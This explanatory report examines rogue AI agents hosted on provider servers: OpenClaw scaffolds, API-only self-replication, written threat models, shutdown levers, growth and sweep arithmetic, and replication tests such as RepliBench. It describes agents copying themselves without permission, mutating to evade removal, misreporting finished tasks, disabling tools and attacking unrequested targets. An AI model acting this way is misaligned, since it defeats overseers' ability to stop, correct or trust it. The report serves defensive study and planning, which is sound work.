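# Rogue AI agents that stay on their provider's servers: what they could do and what could stop them

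## What a hosted agent is and what it needs to keep running

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It can write files, act on websites and hand work to other agents, with little or no human oversight, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, instead emphasizes that an agent decides for itself how to get what the user wants, whereas older software followed a fixed script.

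Most of the capable models run on computers owned by the companies that made them. The agent reaches its model over the internet, one request at a time, and the company can refuse the next request. What such an agent could do against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and what could stop it, depends a good deal on which computer does what and who owns each one.

### One step of a working agent

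A model is stored as a file of learned numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. *Inference* means running the model to produce output. The *provider* is the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. Outside software sends text to the model and receives its reply through the *API* (application programming interface). The *operator* is the person or organisation whose account and instructions the agent runs under.

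The *scaffold* sits between the operator and the provider. It is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and a schedule. Engineers often call it a harness, as does United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). A *hosted agent* is a scaffold plus a model that runs on the provider's servers. The API returns text and never the weights, so the agent has no copy of the model to move elsewhere.

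*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), traces the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the text file that introduces the project.

1. The scaffold, running on the user's own computer, gathers its instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders it may change, and the user's request. It sends all this to OpenAI, with a credential that identifies the account.
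2. OpenAI's server arranges the pieces into a prompt, adds a system message that only OpenAI controls, and runs the model.
3. The model's reply is a request for a tool: run the command that prints the README.
4. The scaffold runs that command on the user's computer.
5. The scaffold adds the result to everything it sent before, and sends the whole lot back.

The loop goes round until a reply contains no further tool request. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

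So the model never touches the README. It produces text, and the operator's machine does the deed. Equally, the operator's machine doesn't choose what to do next: that choice comes from the provider's servers, every time, *before* the action happens. A provider that refuses one request therefore halts the agent in mid-task without going anywhere near the operator's machine. (It does not halt what the agent has already started. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the developers of another scaffold describe commands that go on running in the background after the model's turn has ended.)

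Codex sends the full history with each request so that OpenAI's server need not retain anything between requests. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version. Any continuity the agent has comes from the text the scaffold supplies, and with an ordinary API account, the operator's systems store that text.

Some customers don't run the scaffold themselves. In *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), Anthropic describes Claude Managed Agents, a service in which the company runs the loop as well as the model.

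| Part of the agent | Ordinary API account | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference | Provider | Provider |
| Scaffold | Operator's own or rented machine | Provider |
| Place where commands run | Operator's own or rented machine | Provider's cloud by default, or the operator's |
| History that the agent resumes from | Operator | Provider |

An agent in the right-hand column is about as easy to stop as any software, because one company can shut all of it down. The provider controls only the first row for an agent in the left-hand column, which makes that agent harder to stop.

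### Files, memory and a timer

Unlike Codex in Bolin's example, OpenClaw can act without waiting for somebody to type. It is an open-source scaffold for personal assistants that run around the clock. It spread quickly in early 2026, and several similar systems followed. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) identifies the features these systems share: memory that persists between sessions, tools that reach files and the web, and a link to messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

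OpenClaw agents differ from one another mainly in a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries; IDENTITY.md holds its name; AGENTS.md holds its operating rules; USER.md holds what it should know about its owner; and MEMORY.md holds the facts and decisions worth keeping, with a separate log for each day. These are the agent's *identity files*. A *persona* is a stable character that a model plays. In OpenClaw, a prompt describes the persona, but training also gives the model a character, and the two can mix.

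The scaffold loads the main files into the model's context when a session starts, which is how the "same" agent continues from one session to the next. The default rules in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* give the reason for keeping notes in files: "mental notes do not survive a restart". The folder can also hold skills, which are instructions and small programs for particular jobs. The security analysis *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) treats skills as a separate category from identity and knowledge because their code can run on the machine without the model ever inspecting it.

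An agent can also rewrite these files, including its own rules, so the model may later read instructions that differ from the ones the operator wrote.

The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files at around 50 kilobytes, so they are easy to copy to a second machine. In *API-only replication*, an agent starts another copy of its scaffold and identity files, and the copy calls the same hosted model, so no weights need to be copied. The files can also move to a different scaffold. Nous Research offers a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent's persona and memory into Hermes, the company's own scaffold.

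The agent also has a timer. In early versions, a "heartbeat" woke it every 30 minutes and told it to work through a checklist. By late 2026 the developers had replaced this with ordinary scheduled jobs, as they explain in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, but a standard new installation still creates one that wakes the agent every half hour. The model therefore runs 48 times a day without a request from anyone. Under the default rules, the agent may use these runs to tidy its memory, check on projects and save its own changes, but it must ask before taking any public or outgoing action that the user did not request. Between wake-ups the model does not run, and only the timer, a folder and a waiting program remain.

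The best early evidence on how much agents use this freedom comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In the study, OpenClaw agents had rented machines, email and the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone can download and run). The agents could have written themselves to-do lists and worked through them at each wake-up, but they almost never did. They went back to their owners for instructions, and even an agent with explicit orders to act autonomously did this. Faulty timers explain part of this behavior, but it persisted after an upgrade fixed some of the faults.

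Bau Lab, the Northeastern University laboratory behind the study, gives a livelier account on its website. Its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that the agents set up email without being told how and repaired a broken mail connection at three in the morning. Shapira and colleagues also report that one agent worked through an email set-up by itself over several hours, but they say that setting up the email accounts took a lot of human help and that reliable self-configuration was the exception. The paper deserves more weight because the agents themselves may have written some of the web page. Both describe the models and buggy software of February 2026, so neither is much of a guide to what a newer model would do with a working timer.

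### Four things the agent can lose

A hosted agent needs *an account for inference*, because it can't take another step without one. The provider can close the account or use milder tools. A *rate limit* caps how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an account may use in a given time. A *classifier* is an automated filter that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks some of them. Some providers also run an *identity check*, like the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks run, and providers do seem to withdraw access on those grounds. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) relays complaints from people who say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents.

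The operator can also withdraw the account by cancelling its key, the secret string that identifies it. OpenClaw stores the key in a plain text file, according to the security review in *ASTELD* (2026). An agent with unrestricted access to the machine can therefore probably read it. But the key is stored outside the folder of identity files, so copying only that folder to another machine leaves the copy without the account it needs to use a model.

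An agent needs *a machine for its scaffold*. This can be a laptop, because the heavy computing happens at the provider and the scaffold itself needs very little computing power. Shapira and colleagues rented a small virtual machine for each agent from the cloud company Fly.io, with 20 gigabytes of storage. An operator can switch off a machine at home, and a hosting company can shut down a rented one if it has some reason to investigate it. The machine doesn't stand out much, since from outside it resembles one running any other web application that calls a language model.

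*Money.* Some hosts have free tiers, so the machine may cost nothing, but inference usually costs money. The scaffold resends the history each round, which makes long tasks more expensive than they look. If the first request holds *p* tokens and each round adds *k* more, then *N* rounds send *Np* + *kN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With a first request of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more each round, the scaffold sends 5.95 million tokens over a hundred rounds, although the distinct text is only 109,000 tokens. Bolin explains that providers reuse their computation on the repeated part, so the computing work grows roughly linearly with the number of rounds.

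The operator can stop paying, and a bank or card company can block payments on its own initiative. It is less clear how well this works with cryptocurrency. *Personality Self-Replicators* counts cutting off funds among the main ways to stop an agent, but leaves open how hard it would be to shut down a token completely. Cutting off funds also works more slowly than the other methods, because an agent with prepaid credit keeps running until the credit is gone.

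*Accounts on other services* include those for email, chat, code hosting, marketplaces and social networks. Each company can close only the accounts on its own service. Losing an account limits what the agent can do in the outside world but doesn't stop the loop. An agent without email will struggle to open new accounts or contact people who don't already know it.

The operator can normally withdraw all four, with the partial exception of an account that the agent opened itself, using a password the operator has never seen. So it matters a great deal whether the operator is present and whose side they are on.

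### What makes an agent rogue

An agent is *rogue* when it acts outside what its operator and its provider have authorised. The word describes the agent's conduct and implies nothing about its cause or motives. A misread instruction, a planted message from an outsider and a persistent aim of the model's own can all lead to the same unauthorised email, and the person deciding whether to cut the agent off sees the email before knowing what caused it. Shapira and colleagues similarly use words such as "believed" and "refused" to mean only what an agent visibly did and reported.

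The definition leaves out why the agent misbehaved. The cause matters for preventing a repeat, because clearer instructions may fix a misreading but would do nothing about a persistent aim. To stop an agent that is already running, it is enough to know what the agent is doing.

Some operators want the agent loose. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Automaton, a project whose creator would like to release self-copying agents. Such an agent may follow its operator's instructions exactly and still be rogue, because an operator can't authorise what the provider forbids. Such an operator won't use any of the four levers, which leaves only the provider, the host, the payment companies and the other services to stop the agent.

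A more ordinary operator has stopped watching. The payment card still works and the timer still starts the agent, but nobody reads its messages. Neglect alone doesn't make an agent rogue, since one that keeps sorting the mail for a year after its owner lost interest is still doing its job. But small faults go uncorrected. Shapira and colleagues saw agents fall into loops and use up resources without limit, even with twenty researchers watching. The operator still has every means of controlling the agent, and an alert from the provider or an odd bill may be enough to make them check on it.

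An agent can also depart from its instructions while its operator is watching. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* was asked to keep something confidential but had no tool to delete the email, so it disabled its whole email client, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others obeyed people who were not their owners, or reported a task as finished when it was not. It can be hard to tell whether an agent has broken a rule. Mira, one of the laboratory's agents, began by sending introductions to everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop. OpenClaw's current default rules would class that as an unrequested outgoing action, but it was only a nuisance if no rule covered it at the time.

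None of this is what the *International AI Safety Report* calls a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A hosted agent can be thoroughly rogue while its provider is still able to shut it down by refusing a single request.

### If the agent held the weights

An agent that held its model's weights would have no provider to log, cap, filter or refuse its requests, or to close its account. It would still need money, accounts elsewhere and a machine, which would have to be far more powerful than the one a hosted agent needs. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses the example of a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, which comes to a terabyte, about twenty million times the size of the identity files. Holding that in working memory takes thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Such hardware is expensive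 and sits in a building that somebody owns, so the power to cut the agent off would pass largely from the provider to the host. An agent could get weights without stealing them, because open-weight models are free to download, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that whoever downloads them can use and modify them without restriction. The smaller ones run on a single good computer.

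## Written threat models: how a hosted agent might spread and where it could be cut off

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how something could go wrong, written so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published one for runaway AI agents, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It assumes that the agents have their own copy of the weights.

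### If the weights get out first

In METR's threat model, the weights first leave the developer's control, for example because the developer releases them or somebody steals them. Agents running on those weights earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. They also spread across many small sites, so that if authorities find one, the rest keep running. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening at scale, and thought the population might grow until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

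METR based its revenue figure on business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. By its estimate, agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The market is large enough for this, but the 5% share is an assumption, and agents would have to compete with human fraudsters for the same victims. The compute estimate has the same weakness, because the number of agents depends on how many chips the revenue can buy.

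A hosted agent could follow some of this chain but not all of it:

| Step | Agent that holds the weights (METR's case) | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Get a model to run on | Needs a copy of the weights | Needs an account with a provider |
| Earn money | Same problem for both | Same problem for both |
| Get computing power | Needs data-centre chips for a large model | Needs one small machine |
| Multiply | Needs more chips once the first set is busy | Needs more inference credit |
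| Survive attempts at shutdown | No provider can refuse its requests | The provider can refuse every request |

Earning money is the only step that doesn't depend on who holds the weights. At the other steps, a hosted agent has a much easier start but a much weaker defence. No agent seems to have completed the first step in METR's chain yet, at least by its own efforts. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but still calls full escape hypothetical.

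### The fifty-kilobyte version

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, is about API-only replication, in which an agent copies its 50 kilobytes of identity files but not the model's weights. Eggsyntax credits RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute that included this "API only" case in 2025. The essay was a response to Moltbunker, a project that advertised computing without central gatekeepers, on which agents could run and copy themselves. Eggsyntax thought Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, and a commenter who looked into it found no working demonstration, but a working version seemed plausible within a year.

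The essay's main example is deliberately harmless. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its identity files across and starts the new agent. There are then two BobClaws with the same personality and apparent goals.

Nothing has gone wrong so far, because Alice asked for a copy and can delete it in the morning. The case becomes worrying if Alice stops paying attention, if the copies run scams or use up a lot of resources, or if they end up on a machine that no responsible person controls. It doesn't matter much to eggsyntax whether the agent got loose because a human told it to spread, because a human's prompt had this effect by accident, or because an ordinary persona behaved in an unlikely way.

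The files are easy to copy because, even with the agent's history and to-do lists, they total perhaps a megabyte, which a slow home connection can upload in about a second. According to eggsyntax, the models of early 2026 could also set up the software. One commenter objected that websites are good at keeping bots out and that agents kept failing at ordinary sign-up pages.

Earning money is harder. The essay lists agents that had tried prediction markets, gig work, launching cryptocurrency tokens and applying for jobs. Many failed and some succeeded, but hype makes the successes hard to count. For example, one of the products on sale was a guide to making money with OpenClaw. The essay also predicts that agents will compete well on any task they can do, because they can work for much less than a human. That holds only if inference is cheap relative to what the task pays.

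### Four places to cut it off

Somebody has to notice the agent before it can be stopped, and one that does no visible harm may run unnoticed for a long time. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives four ways to stop an agent once it has been noticed.

The hosting company can shut down the server. This works well when the agent runs on an ordinary host's server and is visible on the open web, less well when the agent is hard to find, and worst when it runs on a distributed system that no single company can shut down.

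The *model provider* can refuse to serve such agents. The essay calls this a partial solution, because an agent can switch to a different company's model. Human attackers already do this. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence described several who moved to open models after running into Claude's safeguards (Sabin 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). But in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, so an agent that switched after a leading provider refused to serve it would often have become less competent.

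Banks and payment companies can cut off a hosted agent's funds, though eggsyntax worries that agents using cryptocurrency could move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. One commenter replied that token payments leave a public trail, which would be very hard for an agent to hide.

Finally, *security researchers* can look for flaws in the scaffold and use them to disable agents running on it. People found many flaws in OpenClaw in its first weeks, but its developers were patching them quickly, so nobody can say how long this option would last. Legitimate users' agents would also have the same flaws, a problem the essay doesn't discuss.

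A provider can stop every copy of the agent that calls its model, but a host can stop only the copies on its own machines. The argument is therefore mostly about whether the agent can keep running without that provider.

The essay recommends that all three kinds of company plan ahead. Hosts could look for servers that call language models frequently, providers could work out how to recognise and block this kind of agent, and financial firms could decide when to require stricter identity checks. None of these signals distinguishes a rogue agent from a well-behaved one.

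### Closer to a computer virus than to a takeover

The expected harms in *Personality Self-Replicators* are cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam, manipulative content, and a drain on other people's computing power and bandwidth. Criminals already do all this, and agents could do more of it at lower cost. The essay doesn't treat these agents as a likely threat to human survival.

Its closest comparison is the computer virus, which also needs a host system and may be used for anything from mischief to profit. Viruses cost a lot of money, waste time and damage trust, and they can be hard to eradicate, but they don't threaten civilisation. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

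The comparison is imperfect. An agent can look for another way when something blocks its plan, which an ordinary virus can't do. But a hosted agent has to rely on its provider to run the model for every step, and the provider would want to stop it. A virus carries everything it needs in its own code, and Emotet's operators never had to rely on a hostile company for each of its next moves.

On this view, agents that copied their own weights would be far more dangerous than hosted ones, because a model able to do that would be capable enough to make a takeover a real risk. Hosted rogue agents should appear sooner, since operating that way takes much less skill. The two threats would eventually merge, once agents can steal weights reliably or run well on open ones.

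One commenter thought that early, clumsy replicators might do some good by using up the easiest money before more capable ones arrive. Eggsyntax agreed that there are a few such upsides, including the chance of an early warning, but said the case for direct harm seemed clearer.

### Expensive, passive and tied to a few companies

The most practical criticism of *Personality Self-Replicators* came from a commenter who ran an OpenClaw agent for research. The commenter doubted that crypto scams could pay for many effective agents, because each needed a frontier model with a long memory, which was expensive.

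Another commenter gave the example of an agent holding one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, enough at the time to buy about 500 million tokens of inference. The agent could give all the tokens to one copy or start a hundred copies with 5 million each. The commenter expected agents to favour the hundred, because a thief who emptied one copy's wallet would leave the other 99 running.

But 5 million tokens is not much. An agent that wakes every half hour and sends one 10,000-token request each time uses 480,000 tokens a day. It would use up its allowance in a little over ten days just by waking up. A single task of a hundred rounds, at the sizes used earlier for the Codex example, would send 5.95 million tokens, which is more than the whole allowance. Discounts for repeated text would stretch the allowance somewhat. Splitting the money protects against theft but leaves each copy very little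 time to earn what it needs to keep running. Cheaper inference would give each copy more time.

The research user also found the agent passive, since it constantly asked permission. The user believed that even a deliberate attempt to set it up for "nefarious self-perpetuating deeds" would fail because the model wasn't inclined to do them. Shapira and colleagues saw similar behavior in February 2026, when agents kept going back to their owners for instructions. However, these observations are about particular models, and training can change how passive a model is. By that summer, agents in a test at OpenAI were attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

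The same commenter expected open-weight models to catch up with the frontier models of March 2026 in six to nine months, and thought this would change the situation because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and run it anywhere. In a brief reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of the commenter's points.

Another commenter took the worry about open models further, arguing that refusing inference can't stop an agent that can move between providers or fall back on a local model. The fuller reply this time was that open models were still bad at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models had "a very powerful point of intervention", though intervening would get much harder once the agents were sufficiently diverse. On this reasoning, the case for provider control is temporary, and it depends on a gap between open and closed models that nobody has promised to maintain.

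### A worked example of growth

Neither METR's model nor the essay settles how hard a provider would have to work to keep such agents from multiplying. Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps illustrate the question.

Suppose each copy starts another copy once every 10 days on average, and each has a 5% chance per day of removal, whether by a host, a bank, an annoyed owner or its own mistakes. New copies add 10% a day and removals subtract 5%, so the population grows by about 5% a day:

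*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(0.05*t*)

Here *N*₀ is the starting number and *t* is the time in days. The population doubles every ln 2 / 0.05 ≈ 14 days. In 30 days it grows by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, so 100 copies become about 450.

Now suppose the provider searches for these agents every 30 days and closes the accounts it finds. To end up where it started, it must cut 450 back to 100, which means removing about 78%. If it removes 70% each time, the population still grows by a third every month. The required share depends heavily on how often the provider looks:

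| Time between sweeps | Share each sweep must remove to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% |
| 14 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 78% |
| 60 days | 95% |

A mediocre filter run every week works better than a good one run every two months. Raising the routine removal rate also works, and at 10% a day the growth stops without any sweeps.

The result is sensitive to how soon a new copy can start copying itself. The calculation assumes it can do so right away, with the same chance every day. If each copy instead had to wait a full 10 days before making its first copy, and 10 more before each one after that, the population would double only about every 36 days, and the monthly sweep would need to catch just 44% of copies. An agent that must first find money and open accounts might well have to wait, so the 78% figure should not be taken as a real-world estimate.

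Removing copies is also much more effective early, when there are few of them. At these rates, a single copy's line has a 50% chance of eventually dying out through bad luck, even without a sweep. With five independent copies, the chance that all five lines die out is about 3%.

### Why copies can fall together

The sweep calculation uses averages, so it can miss that hosted agents may all depend on the same thing, which is the most useful fact about them.

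Suppose an agent has 20 copies running and the provider's sweep removes 78% of them on average. If the provider has to find each copy separately, with an independent 78% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.78^20, or about 0.7%. On average, four or five copies escape and the growth starts again. If all 20 copies instead use one account, or share a feature that the provider either recognises or doesn't, there is a 78% chance that all 20 stop at once. The sweep removes the same number of copies on average in both cases, but it is about a hundred times more likely to remove all of them in the second.

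Sharing an account is also the easiest way for a copy to get started. Because the account key isn't among the identity files, a new copy needs either its parent's key or its own account. If it uses the parent's key, cancelling that one account stops the parent and every copy that shares it. New accounts are safer for the agents, but each one costs money, takes effort to set up and may require an identity check. Copies that share a wallet, a host or a version of the scaffold have similar weak points.

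When the copies are all alike, the provider may also fail to recognise any of them. This happens 22% of the time in the example, and the sweep then catches none. Even a sweep that catches every copy on one provider's model can fail to end the spread if other copies use a second provider's. Suppose 90% of the copies use one company's model and 10% use another's. If the first company removes all its copies and the second does nothing, the remaining tenth grows back to the original number in about 46 days.

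### Mutation and selection

An agent can rewrite its own identity files, so a copy can come to differ from its parent. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats each change as a mutation. Changes that help an agent last longer or make more copies become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. The essay compares these agents to chain letters, which spread just as well when their contents are false, so an agent can multiply even if its personality is "fake".

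Each agent would then try to get round the obstacles it meets, while selection across many agents would favour those that happen to be good at spreading. Agents could also borrow parts of each other's files and, unlike living organisms, deliberately redesign their copies. Over time, eggsyntax expects agents to become more able and more inclined to spread.

A commenter concluded that removing most but not all of the agents may be the worst thing defenders could do, for the same reason that an unfinished course of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria.

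In the growth example, suppose 10 of the 1,000 initial copies have a change that makes them harder to catch. Each monthly sweep removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of the resistant ones.

| After sweep | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 444 | 22 | 466 |
| 2 | 199 | 50 | 249 |
| 3 | 89 | 113 | 202 |
| 4 | 40 | 252 | 292 |
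| 5 | 18 | 565 | 583 |
| 6 | 8 | 1,266 | 1,274 |

The number of rogue agents would fall for three months. By the sixth month there would be more than at the start, nearly all of them resistant. A provider that tracked only the total would notice the problem late, so it should also check whether each sweep catches a smaller share of the agents than the one before.

The commenter concluded that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are fairly sure it will get every agent in the group. That seems too strong, because in the table the sweeps still keep the number of agents far lower for several months than it would be without them, which gives defenders time to find a better filter. The commenter's argument better supports following up quickly.

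Selection is also limited in a way specific to hosted agents, because an agent can change its files but not the model's training. If the provider has trained the model to refuse fraud, every copy of the agent runs on that training, and rewriting its persona helps only if wording alone can get past the refusal. The provider can also retrain or replace the model, and a change that helped under the old model may be useless under the new one. Selection could still favour agents that move to more permissive models, so the strength of this limit depends on how good those models are.

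In the discussion, eggsyntax cautioned that many evolutionary lineages go extinct, and that the outcome depends on how often a changed copy does better than its parent, which nobody had measured. A proposal to release friendly replicators as a kind of immune system also met with doubt, because agents that put effort into being useful would probably lose to agents that put all their effort into spreading, and the friendly ones might mutate too.

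### Amodei's swarm

The best-known warning about runaway agents comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which is a network of hijacked computers that one party controls. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

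Amodei's warning extrapolates from the incident at OpenAI that summer, in which a group of agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He argues that the damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited, and that equally misaligned agents with the capabilities another 6 to 12 months of fast progress might bring could cause a catastrophe. That window runs from March to September 2027 and hasn't begun yet.

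Amodei doesn't mention stolen weights in this warning, and the incident behind it didn't require them. A swarm could do enormous damage while its model stayed on the provider's servers, if it worked faster than the provider reacted. Being "persistent" would be harder. Most hijacked computers can't run a frontier model, so once the provider refuses the swarm's requests, the agents need a different model or a stolen copy of the old one to keep making decisions. They can still leave behind ordinary malware, which runs without a model. Cutting off inference would then stop the swarm from adapting, but the infected machines would stay infected.

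Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas a swarm needs models and computing power. He said a commercial provider can watch the swarm and cut it off. Open models remove that control, but somebody still has to pay for the computing, and "either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", he said. The next month, Anthropic gave a further warning about AI botnets in which "there's no centralised point to shut off", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). An expert quoted in the same report detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Lee and Anthropic can both be right, because a botnet has a central shutoff point if its agents all call one company's model, but not if they run on many separate copies of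 an open model.

Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify doubted the scale, telling Sabin that taking over the whole internet is close to impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. But a swarm wouldn't need to take over all of it, because breaking into a few widely used software suppliers could have effects around the world, as Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel pointed out.

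*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a similar disagreement about whether an agent could escape its provider's control. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described an agent that arranges to run on hardware outside OpenAI's control, after which "they can't unplug you". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called this completely unrealistic because the smartest models need massive data centres.

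Thickstun's objection applies to an agent that takes its model with it. It may be slightly too strong even in that case, since the thirteen chips in the earlier example of a 500-billion-weight model would fit in two ordinary AI servers, although the largest models may need many more. The objection hardly applies to API-only replication, because the model keeps running in the same data centre. But Aguirre's conclusion also fails in that case, because the provider can still unplug the data centre.

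### From necessary steps to odds

An agent can spread by API-only replication only if five things happen: it starts copying itself without permission, the copy gets access to a model, the copy finds a machine, the copy covers its costs, and nobody stops it before it makes another copy. A defender who reliably blocks any one of these stops the spread, so the written models are useful even to someone who thinks the danger is remote.

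The same list gives almost no information about how likely the danger is. If each step has a 90% chance of success and the chances are independent, all five succeed 59% of the time. At 50% each, the figure is 3%. A critic and a believer can therefore agree on what the steps are and still give estimates that differ by a factor of about twenty. Even at 3%, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 96% of the time. The steps' chances of success probably aren't independent either, since a more capable model would do better at several steps at once.

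The forecasts in this debate are personal judgments. In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, one commenter gave even odds of seeing such agents by the end of 2026, while eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from them that year below 20%, excluding scams started by humans. The two estimates are compatible, because a clumsy replicator could appear and do little damage.

To replace the guesses, eggsyntax proposed a series of tests. They would check whether an agent can open and fund an account with a host, get itself running there, and stay active for a week, and whether it then makes further copies. They would also measure how often it does any of this without being told to, across a range of personas.

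## Capability tests: can models do the separate tasks?

Researchers were testing some of these steps well before eggsyntax's proposal. In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, studied "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and change its approach when something fails.

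### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a computer's files. One of the hardest was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. Human overseers intercepted the emails and acted as the victim. When an agent refused a task, the overseers edited the refusal and let the agent continue, so that the tests would measure the models' ability rather than their willingness.

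The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, and no agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks. They got stuck in loops, made up results and blamed the wrong thing when a command failed.

Two of the failed tasks come close to API-only replication. One was to write a new agent that calls OpenAI's API, and the other was to make sure the agent's own scaffold would start again after a crash or a reboot. All four agents failed both. One ran a command that would have shut the agent down if its scaffold had really been on that machine. Part of what stopped these 2023 agents is now gone, because an agent today wouldn't have to write either program. It could use OpenClaw, which is free to download and comes with a loop and a timer.

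The 12 tasks were deliberately easier than real replication, so a model able to replicate should have passed most or all of them. On that basis, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate. They also warned that the result was weak evidence about the next generation of models, or about the same models with better scaffolds or more training. OpenAI later ran replication tasks on GPT-4o, which completed none of them in 100 trials but managed some of the steps.

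### RepliBench

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests. They asked what an agent must be able to do to replicate, then what each of those abilities requires, and so on until they reached tasks small enough to test. This produced 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four domains. AISI ran the agents in a sealed-off environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud hosts, where it could.

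A hosted agent doesn't need all four domains:

| Domain | Example of a task | Does a hosted agent need it? | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud account | Yes | Good, except at identity checks |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights off a protected server | No | Success only against simple security |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine, which then does the same | Partly | Weak |
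| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Yes | Weak |

A low score in the third domain could come from work that a hosted agent would never have to do. In the domain's main example, the agent has to get a model's weights running on a new machine and then start the agent program there. A hosted agent can skip the work of getting the weights running.

Black and colleagues published little about the API-only case, and AISI's summaries give no separate score for it. Readers have to use the other scores to estimate how a hosted agent would have done.

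In *RepliBench*, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of 20. Some of the families involve taking model weights, which a hosted agent wouldn't need to do, so these totals don't show how many of the 15 it would need.

The models did best where a task had a well-defined interface. They could navigate a cloud company's website, rent a server of a sensible size and handle cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the simulated identity check, although AISI expected later models to do much better. They also had trouble setting up an agent that would keep running reliably. This was probably a more serious weakness for a hosted agent than failing the identity check, because many such agents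 already have accounts that their operators opened.

### One success in ten

The score that Black and colleagues used, called pass@10, is more generous than it looks. Suppose each attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

This exceeds 50% once *p* is above about 6.7%, so a model that fails a task 13 times out of 14 still meets the 50% threshold.

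Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on how easily an agent can retry after failing. If each attempt at a task has a 6.7% chance of success, an agent that gets one attempt per task will finish a chain of five tasks about once in 740,000 tries. With ten attempts per task, it will finish about once in 32. An agent installing software can keep trying for as long as its inference credit lasts. But a company that has just turned down a suspicious application for an account may check the next one more closely, and an agent that sends its money to the wrong address can't retry with the same money.

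A generous score makes sense for an early warning, because if a model fails a task in all ten attempts, there is less reason to worry that it will succeed by luck. But "passes 15 of 20 families" doesn't mean the model can do those tasks reliably, and a hosted agent trying to keep itself running would have to do some of them repeatedly.

### Later scores

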